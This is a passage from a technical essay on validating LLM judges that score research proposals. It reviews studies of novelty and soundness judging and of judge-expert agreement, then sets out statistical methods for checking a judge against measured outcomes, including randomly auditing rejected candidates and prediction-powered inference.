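The scoring rule exaggerates how much the LLM judges seem to overrate generated questions, because it compares the highest of GPT-5.5's five scores with the score of a single question from the paper. A judge that scored all six questions at random, with no ties, would put one of GPT-5.5's on top five times out of six (83%). Gemini's 82% could therefore come from noise alone. The experts weren't very consistent either. They agreed on 60% of cases, and their overall preferences would have produced about 49% agreement by chance.

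The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate the severity of this problem from 0 to 3, the papers' own questions averaged 0.47 and the least narrow of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35. Using the best of five should have favored GPT-5.5, yet its questions were still rated narrower. A judge may thus detect a specific weakness when asked about it directly, but miss it when asked whether a question is novel. Embeddings didn't detect the problem, since the papers' own questions were more similar to the background papers than the generated ones were.

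A judge's verdicts on novelty can also depend heavily on small details of the prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs judged the novelty of research ideas. The novel ideas came from highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ones came either from poorly rated submissions or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea.

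One prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. Leaving out the reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea and lowered its accuracy on those pairs by 52.6 percentage points. Some of the changed verdicts may have become ties, which counted as wrong. But the verdicts were unstable even if some of the labels are mistaken, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

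The Genesys reviewer grades one proposal at a time, and changes to the set-up had smaller effects when judges graded single ideas. When the test included generated ideas, no single change moved a judge's macro-F1 by more than 13 points. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88.9 and GPT-5.4 reached 70.5. Both scores are far higher than those on RINoBench, largely because the judge only had to separate two groups from opposite extremes. The novel ideas also came from papers that were better in general, so a judge could do well by recognising quality rather than novelty. The test shows that a good model can separate excellent ideas from simple generated ones, which is easier than sorting proposals that a research system generates from similar prompts.

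Giving the judge related papers, as Genesys does, helped less than one might expect. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the papers had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one case, an idea combined two known concepts in a way that the conference's reviewers had considered original. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, the judge dismissed the idea as a mere combination. This kind of mistake would matter in Genesys, where a fifth of proposals combine units from two existing designs.

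More elaborate judges didn't solve the problem. A newer model with unlimited web search cost ten times as much and scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with a standard set of five abstracts. Two purpose-built novelty checkers, one of them from the research system AI Scientist, did worse than the cheapest simple prompt.

### Rejecting near-copies of programs

Finding near-copies is easier than grading originality, and some systems that evolve computer programs check novelty by using an LLM only to find near-copies. One is *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which repeatedly asks LLMs to improve earlier programs. Before running a new program, it embeds the part of the code that the LLM may change and compares it with the other programs in the same group. If the highest cosine similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, another LLM decides whether the program is meaningfully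 different. This second LLM doesn't have to apply most of the rubric that a Genesys reviewer does, and it judges only programs that resemble an earlier one.

Lange and colleagues tested the filter on circle packing, the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting programs by embedding similarity, which takes little compute, helped substantially. Adding the LLM's verdict brought only a marginal further gain.

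Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tried similar filters more widely, with 12 versions of a simple search program on five tasks. The filters made the candidates more varied on four of the tasks, but they didn't consistently improve the best result. The table shows the average best score on three of the tasks, where higher is better.

| Filter | Circle packing | Shortest route through 100 cities | Cloud job scheduling |
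|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | −1,719 | −91.9 |
| Similarity above 0.95 | 2.19 | −1,777 | −95.8 |
| Similarity above 0.95, then LLM judge | 2.33 | −1,744 | −95.9 |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 2.34 | −1,775 | −91.7 |
| Similarity above 0.8, then LLM judge | 2.26 | −1,735 | −94.8 |
| Exact copies only | 2.04 | −1,721 | −93.9 |

Much of this variation is probably noise. Removing exact copies gave the worst average on circle packing, although it is hard to see how that could do so much harm. The LLM judge did better than the similarity threshold in some cases and worse in others. These results give no sign that more variety reliably leads to better programs, which weakens one practical argument for a novelty filter. By contrast, generating many candidates independently at first and starting the search from those with the best measured scores improved the results of three established search systems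 by 2 to 21%.

The two studies measure partly different benefits. ShinkaEvolve rejects a near-copy before running it, and Lange and colleagues measured progress against the number of programs run, so each rejection saved a run. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured the budget in tokens, including those used on candidates that a filter then discarded. Their filters also decided only which candidates could be starting points for new ones. A filter can therefore be worthwhile for the tests it avoids, even if the extra variety has no benefit.

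This saving is the better argument for a novelty filter in Genesys, where testing is expensive. Each copy the reviewer stops saves an average of $22.54 in coding fees and, at the smallest model size, about one GPU-hour of training. If 5% of proposals were copies, a perfect filter would save about $1.13 in fees per proposal. Comparing embeddings costs far less than that, and an LLM would need to read only the few proposals very close to an earlier one.

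## Agreement with experts when no outcome is available

Originality has no benchmark, so researchers tested novelty judges against the verdicts of human experts. Researchers also rely on expert judgment when an outcome would come too late, would cost too much to measure, or has no agreed definition. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of AI safety research that forecasts risks from future systems. Nobody can check such forecasts today, so the paper treats experts' judgment as the ground truth.

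Agreement with experts has some value even if nobody learns which proposals were best, because a judge that sorts proposals as experienced researchers would can save them time. But such a judge will share the experts' mistakes, including the weak foresight that Si and colleagues found. And since every disagreement counts as the judge's error, a high agreement score can't show that a judge is better than the experts.

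The judge and the experts also have to be rating the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that compared LLM judges with the same set of human ratings of news summaries. Only one of the three gave its judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used, and its prompt confused a lack of fluency in writing with disfluency, a speech disorder.

### Labels from researchers who disagree

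For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

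The table shows how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair. It doesn't count agreement between partners, who may have persuaded each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed little more often than coin tosses would. If their opinions are roughly bell-shaped, an agreement rate $A$ corresponds to a correlation of

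$$r = \sin\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

so 53% is a correlation of about 0.09. A judge that knew exactly what the researchers' opinions had in common would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ with any one of them, and would pick the same proposal about 60% of the time. Labels like these could hardly separate an excellent judge from a mediocre one.

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. It rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues also limited the comparisons to those with strong-confidence preferences, less than a fifth of the total. Some of that rise is probably real, because a conversation can correct misreadings and fill gaps in knowledge. In 17% of the 129 disagreements they classified, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Averaging the partners' first scores without a conversation gave no improvement. However,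 68% is the highest result from six combinations and comes from only about 60 comparisons, with a margin of error of around 12 points, so the rise from 59% to 68% among confident researchers could easily be chance.

More careful reading would not have resolved other disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment could settle some of these. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment would settle.

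Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. In most of these, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated expert performance by taking a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checking which was higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time overall, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

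Both figures cover only pairs in which one researcher was confident of a large difference between the proposals. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and on 16 pairs most researchers in the other group preferred the other proposal. An answer on TASTE is therefore correct if it matches one researcher's considered opinion, which colleagues usually share.

### How models did on TASTE

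Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from July 2026. The average score was 52%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%.

The scores on these 92 pairs vary no more than if 19 people had guessed by tossing coins, and the luckiest of the 19 would be expected to get about 60%. Fable 5's overall score is therefore weak evidence that it can do the task, but its other results are more encouraging. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues increased its reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different research questions when it was given the questions.

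Fable 5 scored only 31% on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The models and the researchers were all told to judge the proposals on their merits, but the models tended to choose the one that answered the question better. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, so some of the low agreement came from the models judging how well each proposal answered the question.

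Baig and colleagues also asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' labels, but in most cases hardly at all with the models' preferences. Those preferences mostly followed the models' judgments of which proposal was more important, which correlated at no more than 0.23 with the labels. A developer could probably have raised agreement with these researchers by asking for the more novel proposal, but without any evidence that the chosen projects would turn out better.

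In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers had revised their judgments after a conversation and the models hadn't. Another calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the benchmark's authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

*TasteVal*, which is separate from TASTE despite the similar name, scores research skill by measured results. On its eight tasks, a model designs experiments, another AI agent codes and runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts while using 2.3 times less compute for experiments (interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the TASTE results, because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model tested there and the tasks are very different. But a benchmark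 that scores agreement with experts could not have shown a model outperforming them.

### Approving unsound proposals

Experts may agree more about whether an experiment can test its hypothesis than about which project is most worthwhile. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on the first, narrower question. Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed the original proposals, without results, for papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. Of the 1,099 proposals, 641 came from papers that the conference's reviewers had rated as sound and 458 from papers they had rated as unsound. Papers with middling ratings were excluded, which should have made the task easier.

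Twelve models then judged each proposal. The standard prompt was a request for an assessment, and a stricter one was an instruction to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the share of proposals the models approved.

| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
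| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, models approved almost three-quarters of the unsound proposals on average. The strict prompt mostly made them approve fewer proposals of both kinds. The average gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so strictness didn't make the models better at telling them apart overall. With the strict prompt, Opus 4.6 separated the two groups better, but GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A developer who wants a stricter reviewer therefore has to test the new prompt on sound proposals as well as unsound ones.

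The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, which weakens the labels because a method can look sounder once it has worked. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one researcher per proposal. The published figures imply that these experts agreed with the ICLR labels on 260 proposals, or 80%. The experts were also harsher than the reviewers, since they called 50 of the 119 proposals labelled as sound unsound.

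The change of labels hardly affected the main result. On these 327 proposals, the models approved 65.3% of those unsound by the ICLR labels and 64.8% of those unsound by the experts' labels. The models' leniency is therefore not an artefact of reviewers having seen the results. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be less lenient. Nobody ran the proposed experiments for this test, so it can't show how much computing time a better judge would have saved.

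### When judges agree with one another

A developer with no outcome data and few experts might ask several LLMs to grade the same proposals and trust the grades they agree on. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, show why this is risky. They had six mid-sized open-weight models score 142 applications for Swedish medical research fellowships from 1994. They ran each model five times on every application and averaged the results.

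The average rank correlation was 0.34 between two models' scores and 0.22 between a model's scores and the human reviewers' scores. In the 26 cases where two expert panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.81. The models did about as well with a title and summary as with the full application, so Sandström and Thelwall describe the models' scores as guesses based on patterns.

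If the models had nothing in common except the quality that the experts also saw, the correlation between two models would be about

$$\frac{r_{\text{model, expert}}^2}{r_{\text{expert, expert}}} = \frac{0.22^2}{0.62} \approx 0.08$$

Even at the low end of the panels' interval, it would be only 0.15. The measured 0.34 is far higher, so the experts' scores didn't reflect most of what the models agreed on.

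That could be a shared bias. Models learn from much of the same text, and several may prefer the same fashionable topics or the same style of writing. If all of them overrate confident summaries, they will agree on which applications are best, and all be wrong for the same reason. Averaging their scores doesn't remove a shared bias. As the number of judges grows, the average's correlation with the experts approaches

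$$\frac{r_{\text{model, expert}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{model, model}}}} = \frac{0.22}{\sqrt{0.34}} \approx 0.38$$

Averaging the scores of more models like these would not raise their agreement with the experts above 0.38, however many a developer added. If the models' scores had in common only what the experts also saw, the limit would be nearly 0.8.

The models may also have agreed on real strengths that the reviewers overlooked, and these reviewers are a doubtful standard. In a 1997 analysis of the same fellowship competition, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details before the models read the applications. A model that ignored an applicant's sex would agree less with biased reviewers than one that guessed it and marked women down.

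Disagreement among LLM judges is not a reliable sign that a case needs a human expert. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open-weight models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. The study estimated each summary's quality after adjusting for how strict or lenient each rater was, and counted a summary as hard to judge when its ratings were still far from those the estimates predicted. The models' and humans' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but their difficulty measures correlated at only 0.145. With only the seven largest models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for difficulty.

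### Testing whether a judge notices changes

Instead of asking experts to grade proposals, a researcher can test the judge with edits whose effect people agree on, as Chen and colleagues did. They define two measures. With $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $T(x)$ for the edited text,

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that should leave the verdict alone}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that should change it}$$

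A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0. It would pass any consistency test even though its verdicts don't depend on the texts, so neither number is very informative without the other.

Chen and colleagues had LLM judges decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The judges averaged 0.945 on $S$ and 0.319 on $R$. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one population to a larger one, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which sentence was the edited one.

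The judges changed their verdict for 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but for only 21% of edits that removed a hedge. They also changed it for about 5.5% of the harmless edits. All seven judges were fairly small models, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.56. With judges like these, a proposer could often replace "may" with "will" without changing the verdict.

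In a similar test, Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound research proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model can evidently spot a severe flaw, but Ho and colleagues found it much less sensitive to subtle ones.

Chen and colleagues also examined the human and benchmark labels that developers use to check judges. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers was labelled as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs were right 55 to 67% of the time on four public sets of labels, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, with 67.4%. A judge could therefore match about two-thirds of those votes without understanding the answers.

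Attempts to remove such clues can create new ones. The first RewardBench tried to keep the better answers from being longer than the worse ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

Chen and colleagues propose taking the rate at which people agree with the labels and subtracting the rate for the best program that uses only surface features. If experts match the labels 77% of the time and the best such program, which only measures length, matches them 65%, a judge has only 12 points in which to show any understanding. If a judge can't beat that program, its agreement with the experts is weak evidence of understanding.

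### From judge to expert to outcome

Suppose that a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with experts' scores, and that in earlier work experts' scores correlated at 0.5 with measured outcomes. It seems to follow that the judge's scores should predict outcomes at least a little, but they may not. If $a$ is the correlation between judge and experts and $b$ the correlation between experts and outcome, the correlation $c$ between judge and outcome can lie anywhere in the range

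$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5, this is $0.25 \pm 0.75$, or from −0.5 to 1.

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with experts' ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the correlation between the judge's scores and the outcome could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so the judge and the outcome are each 60 degrees from the experts. They may point the same way, which gives a correlation of 1, or lie on opposite sides of the experts, 120 degrees apart, which gives −0.5.

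Even under ordinary conditions, a judge can agree with experts whose scores predict the outcome and still correlate negatively with that outcome. Suppose experts score proposals by adding ambition and practicality, the two correlate at −0.5, and only practicality affects the benchmark result. A judge that scores only ambition will then correlate at 0.5 with the experts, and the experts will correlate at 0.5 with the result, but the judge will correlate at −0.5 with the result. A system that built the proposals the judge scored highest would do worse than one that picked at random.

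| Both known correlations | Lowest possible for judge and outcome | Product of the two | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

The judge's correlation with the outcome is certain to be positive only if $a^2 + b^2$ is greater than 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both must be above 0.71, and few of the correlations between judges and experts in this field are that high. If the experts cannot predict the outcome, so that $b$ is 0, even a judge that correlates with them at 0.9 could have a correlation with the outcome anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44.

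The product in the third column is correct only if the judge's scores contain no information about the outcome beyond what the experts' scores contain. Huang and Zhou measured all three correlations for ICLR papers. Their group rating method correlated at 0.242 with reviewers' scores, and reviewers' scores correlated at 0.568 with citations. The product is 0.14, but the method's correlation with citations was 0.38. The product was also too low for their other two methods.

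Having several experts score each candidate can narrow the range, because noise in the experts' scores may be lowering both known correlations. Huang and Zhou estimated the reliability of a single ICLR reviewer's score at 0.33. If both correlations of 0.5 came from single scores that noisy, averaging the scores of very many reviewers would raise each to $0.5/\sqrt{0.33} = 0.87$, and the correlation between judge and outcome would have to be at least 0.5. But averaging removes only the reviewers' separate errors. If the correlations stayed near 0.5 because the reviewers all valued something that doesn't affect the outcome, the correlation between judge and outcome could still be negative.

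## How to design a validity check

A judge may agree with experts and still give scores that don't predict outcomes, so a team that relies on a judge has to measure some outcomes and compare them with the scores. A research system already produces much of this data when it builds and tests candidates. The team's main task is to settle several questions before the results come in.

### The procedure

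1. Name the decision that the score serves. If the score decides which proposals to reject, the check needs outcomes for some rejected ones, not just for approved designs. The team should also write down the smallest correlation that would justify keeping the judge, since it is easy to make excuses for a weak result afterwards.

2. Fix the outcome in advance, including the benchmarks, one model size for every candidate, and a rule for candidates that crash. A team that compares four ratings with five outcomes has 20 correlations to choose from. If the judge were useless and the 20 tests independent, at least one would still look significant 64% of the time.

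3. Hide the results from the judge, and the scores from anyone who can affect the results. An engineer or coding agent that sees a rating of 4.8 may spend longer debugging that design, and the score then helps to produce the outcome it seems to predict. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, plan a similar safeguard for an AI tutor in dental hygiene. Their experts will grade its answers without ever seeing the judges' scores.

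4. Rate each candidate several times, to find out how much of the score is noise. If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has 0.75. Some of the repeats should use reworded instructions, although Zhu warns that three wordings are too few to measure the effect of wording precisely. If the working system uses only one rating per candidate, the correlation for single ratings is the one that counts. The team also needs a rule for unusable replies. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's replies on 30 of 210 answers didn't contain ten clear verdicts. At one pass mark, the judge's decisions were 92.8% accurate without those answers and 79.5% accurate if they counted as errors.

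5. Compare candidates within each judge and task, because differences between judges or tasks can create a correlation or hide one. The simplest way is to subtract each group's average score and average outcome, then correlate what is left. This costs some precision. With 200 candidates in 50 groups of four, the result is about as precise as one from 150 candidates.

6. Report an interval as well as a coefficient. A correlation of 0.20 from 194 unrelated candidates has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.33. Candidates from the same task or family resemble one another, so the team should use a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random many times and recalculates the coefficient each time. Landesberg did this 1,000 times with prompts as the groups, which gave the 21% recovery an interval from 18.9% to 23.3%.

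### How many candidates to measure

Power is the chance that a check will find a statistically significant correlation if there is a real one of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of candidates is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is close to $r$ itself when $r$ is small. The last column of the table allows for an outcome that is half noise, the rough guess for Genesys.

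| Correlation with a noise-free outcome | Candidates if the outcome has no noise | Candidates if half its variation is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 782 | 1,566 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 172 |

With only 30 candidates and a noise-free outcome, the check would miss a correlation of 0.3 almost two times in three.

When outcomes are noisy, measuring more candidates usually works better than measuring each one twice. In the bottom row, 172 candidates with one run each are enough. Running each candidate twice would reduce the number of candidates needed to 129 but increase the number of runs to 258. A few repeated runs still help estimate how noisy the outcome is.

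The rule for keeping a judge shouldn't be easier to pass with a smaller sample. In the pipeline that DeShong and colleagues propose, a judge that runs on local hardware remains a candidate for a given metric unless it agrees detectably less with two commercial judges than they agree with each other. They point out that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the judges are equivalent. A smaller test would detect fewer differences and so keep more judges. For a check against outcomes, it is safer to keep a judge only if the whole interval for its correlation with the outcome is above zero, or above the smallest useful correlation if the team can do enough runs.

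### Learning about rejected candidates

A team can check for wrongful rejections by running a random share of the rejected proposals. Suppose that a system generates 1,000 proposals, and its reviewer approves 600 and rejects 400. The team runs all 600 approved proposals and 40 of the rejected ones, chosen by a random-number generator. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.04, as fitness did in Genesys, the margin of error for the rejected group's mean is

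$$1.96 \times \frac{0.04}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.012$$

If the 40 average 0.59 and the 600 average 0.61, the difference is 0.02, with an interval from about 0.007 to 0.033, which would mean the reviewer is rejecting proposals that are weaker on average.

To describe all 1,000 proposals, the team has to give each of the 40 a weight of ten, because each represents ten rejected proposals. The weighted mean is 0.602. A plain average of the 640 results would be 0.609, which is too high because rejected proposals make up 40% of the pool but only 6% of the results. The same weights go into the correlation:

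$$r_w = \frac{\sum w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_w)(y_i - \bar{y}_w)}{\sqrt{\sum w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_w)^2 \; \sum w_i (y_i - \bar{y}_w)^2}}$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 divided by candidate $i$'s chance of being run, and $\bar{x}_w$ and $\bar{y}_w$ are the weighted means. This correlation covers the full range of scores, so it avoids the range restriction that comes from using only approved designs.

Large weights reduce precision. A rough measure of the equivalent number of equally weighted candidates is

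$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{600 \times 1^2 + 40 \times 10^2} \approx 217$$

so the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.13. Running 100 rejected proposals instead of 40 would raise the equivalent number to 455 and cut the margin to 0.09.

Forty runs are less informative about rare successes. It would be encouraging if none of the 40 did as well as the best tenth of the approved designs, but up to about 7% of the rejected proposals, or 29 of the 400, could still be that good.

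The team has to choose at random which rejected proposals to run. If someone picked the most promising ones, the reviewer would look worse than it is. The proposals don't all need the same chance of selection. A team considering moving the pass mark could run more of the proposals just below it, as long as it records each proposal's chance and weights the results accordingly. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that such methods work only if every kind of case has a real chance of selection. In a system like Genesys, the team also has to build the draft that the reviewer rejected, not a later revision.

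### Comparing the judge with simpler predictors

The team should compare the judge with simpler predictors of the outcome, because the judge is unnecessary if one of them works equally well. Comparing it with the proposal's length would show whether the judge mostly rewards longer text. Another predictor to test is a simple model based on the design's components, like the classifier that partly predicted fitness in Genesys. The team should train this model on earlier candidates and test it on later ones, keeping related designs in the same split.

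A third alternative to compare with the judge is a short pilot run, in which the team trains each design for a small fraction of the usual time and uses the early result to predict the final one. Pilot runs require working code, so they can't replace a judge that screens proposals before coding. But both draw on the same budget, so the team should check whether spending the judge's fees on pilot runs instead would improve selection more.

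The judge earns its place only if it adds to what the rivals already predict. Suppose that the judge's score $x$ correlates at 0.30 with the outcome $y$, the component model's prediction $z$ correlates at 0.40 with the outcome, and the two predictors correlate at 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation between the judge's score and the outcome, holding the component model's prediction constant, is 0.13. Adding the judge raises $R^2$ by

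$$\frac{(r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz})^2}{1 - r_{xz}^2} = \frac{(0.30 - 0.50 \times 0.40)^2}{1 - 0.50^2} \approx 0.013$$

The judge accounts for 9% of the variation in the outcome on its own, but adding it to the component model raises the share explained only from 16% to 17.3%. The correlation between prediction and outcome would rise from 0.40 to 0.42, so a system that picks the top candidate would gain only about 4% more. If the two predictors were uncorrelated, the judge would add the full 9 percentage points and the correlation would be 0.50.

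A small gain in predictive value is hard to confirm. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.13 with 80% power requires about 490 candidates, compared with 85 for the judge's correlation of 0.30. If there are several rival predictors, the team can fit one regression without the judge's score and another with it, then compare their $R^2$ on new candidates. The comparison needs new candidates because adding any predictor, even pure noise, never lowers $R^2$ on the data used for fitting.

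### Estimating an average from many scores and few outcomes

A team may also want to know how good a group of candidates is on average when it can measure only a few of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining a few measured outcomes with many predictions. With $n$ measured candidates, $N$ unmeasured ones and a prediction $f$ for each, the estimated average is

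$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unmeasured}} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{measured}} (f_i - y_i)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it by the average error on the measured candidates.

In the invented example, suppose the judge also forecasts each rejected proposal's outcome. For the 40 measured proposals, its forecasts average 0.62 and the actual results average 0.59, so its forecasts are 0.03 too high on average. Its forecasts for the 360 unmeasured proposals average 0.63, and subtracting 0.03 gives a corrected average of 0.60.

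The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. Because the measured proposals are a random sample, the judge's expected error is the same in both groups, and the subtraction removes it. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimator is unbiased at any sample size.

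Unbiased doesn't mean precise, though. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{f-y}$ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors and $\sigma_f$ that of its forecasts. If the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes and correlate with them at 0.3, the margin for the rejected group is 0.015, wider than the 0.012 from ignoring the judge.

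A later version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the forecasts by a weight that shrinks toward zero when they are uninformative. The weight also converts units, so grades from 0 to 5 can replace forecasts. With the best possible weight, a correlation of 0.3 leaves the margin at about 0.012, and a correlation of 0.7 lowers it to 0.009, the same margin the team would get by measuring 72 proposals instead of 40 without forecasts. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give the rule of thumb that, with a large unmeasured pool, the number of measured outcomes needed falls by about $R^2$, the squared correlation, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 49% for 0.7.

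The team has to estimate the best weight from the same few outcomes, which adds error. The *PPI++* paper describes the method as essentially never worse than using the measured outcomes alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be worse in small samples. For bell-shaped data and a very large unmeasured pool, the method helps only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or 0.16 with 40 outcomes. Using the same outcomes to choose the weight and estimate the average can also make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, the team can choose the weight on one half of the outcomes, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results, but the correlation must then be above 0.24.

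*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of using its verdicts can improve an estimate more than doubling the number of measured outcomes would. The paper also shows that high agreement between verdicts and outcomes doesn't guarantee any saving in measurements. Suppose that 90% of candidates succeed and a judge approves a random 90%. Its verdicts match the outcomes 82% of the time and its approval rate equals the success rate, but the verdicts contain no information about which candidates succeed, so they save no measurements.

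The forecasts must also be independent of the measured outcomes. If the team tunes the judge on the same 40 results it uses for the correction, the errors will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and found that it produced overconfident intervals in a test with house prices.

Prediction-powered inference corrects only the average error, so it doesn't make individual scores trustworthy. Among the rejected proposals, the judge might overestimate one by 0.10 and underestimate another by 0.04, which averages out to the same 0.03. Subtracting 0.03 from both forecasts leaves each one wrong and doesn't change which proposal ranks higher. The saving also depends on the square of the correlation. A judge that ranked candidates backwards, with a correlation of −0.7, would therefore improve the estimated average as much as one with a correlation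 of 0.7, provided its scores were given a negative weight. A precise average doesn't justify letting the judge choose candidates.

### What to report

*LLJ Cards*, which Chehbouni and colleagues published in September 2026, has 45 questions on five cards covering the context, the criteria, the pilot stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. On the set-up card, researchers record the model's version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings, the full prompt, the cost, and how the final score is calculated. These details matter because companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, and in some published studies the researchers identify the model only as "ChatGPT". On the evaluation card, they report baselines, results more detailed than overall averages, and the limits of the evaluation.

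Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around text summaries, safety training and data labelling, so the cards need additions for a check on research proposals. The team should also report how many candidates the system generated, rejected, ran and finished, how it chose which rejected ones to run, how noisy the outcome was, and how well each rival did. For a judge that picks the best of several candidates, Landesberg recommends reporting at least the overall correlation, the correlation within prompts, recovery, and how often the judge picks the best candidate.

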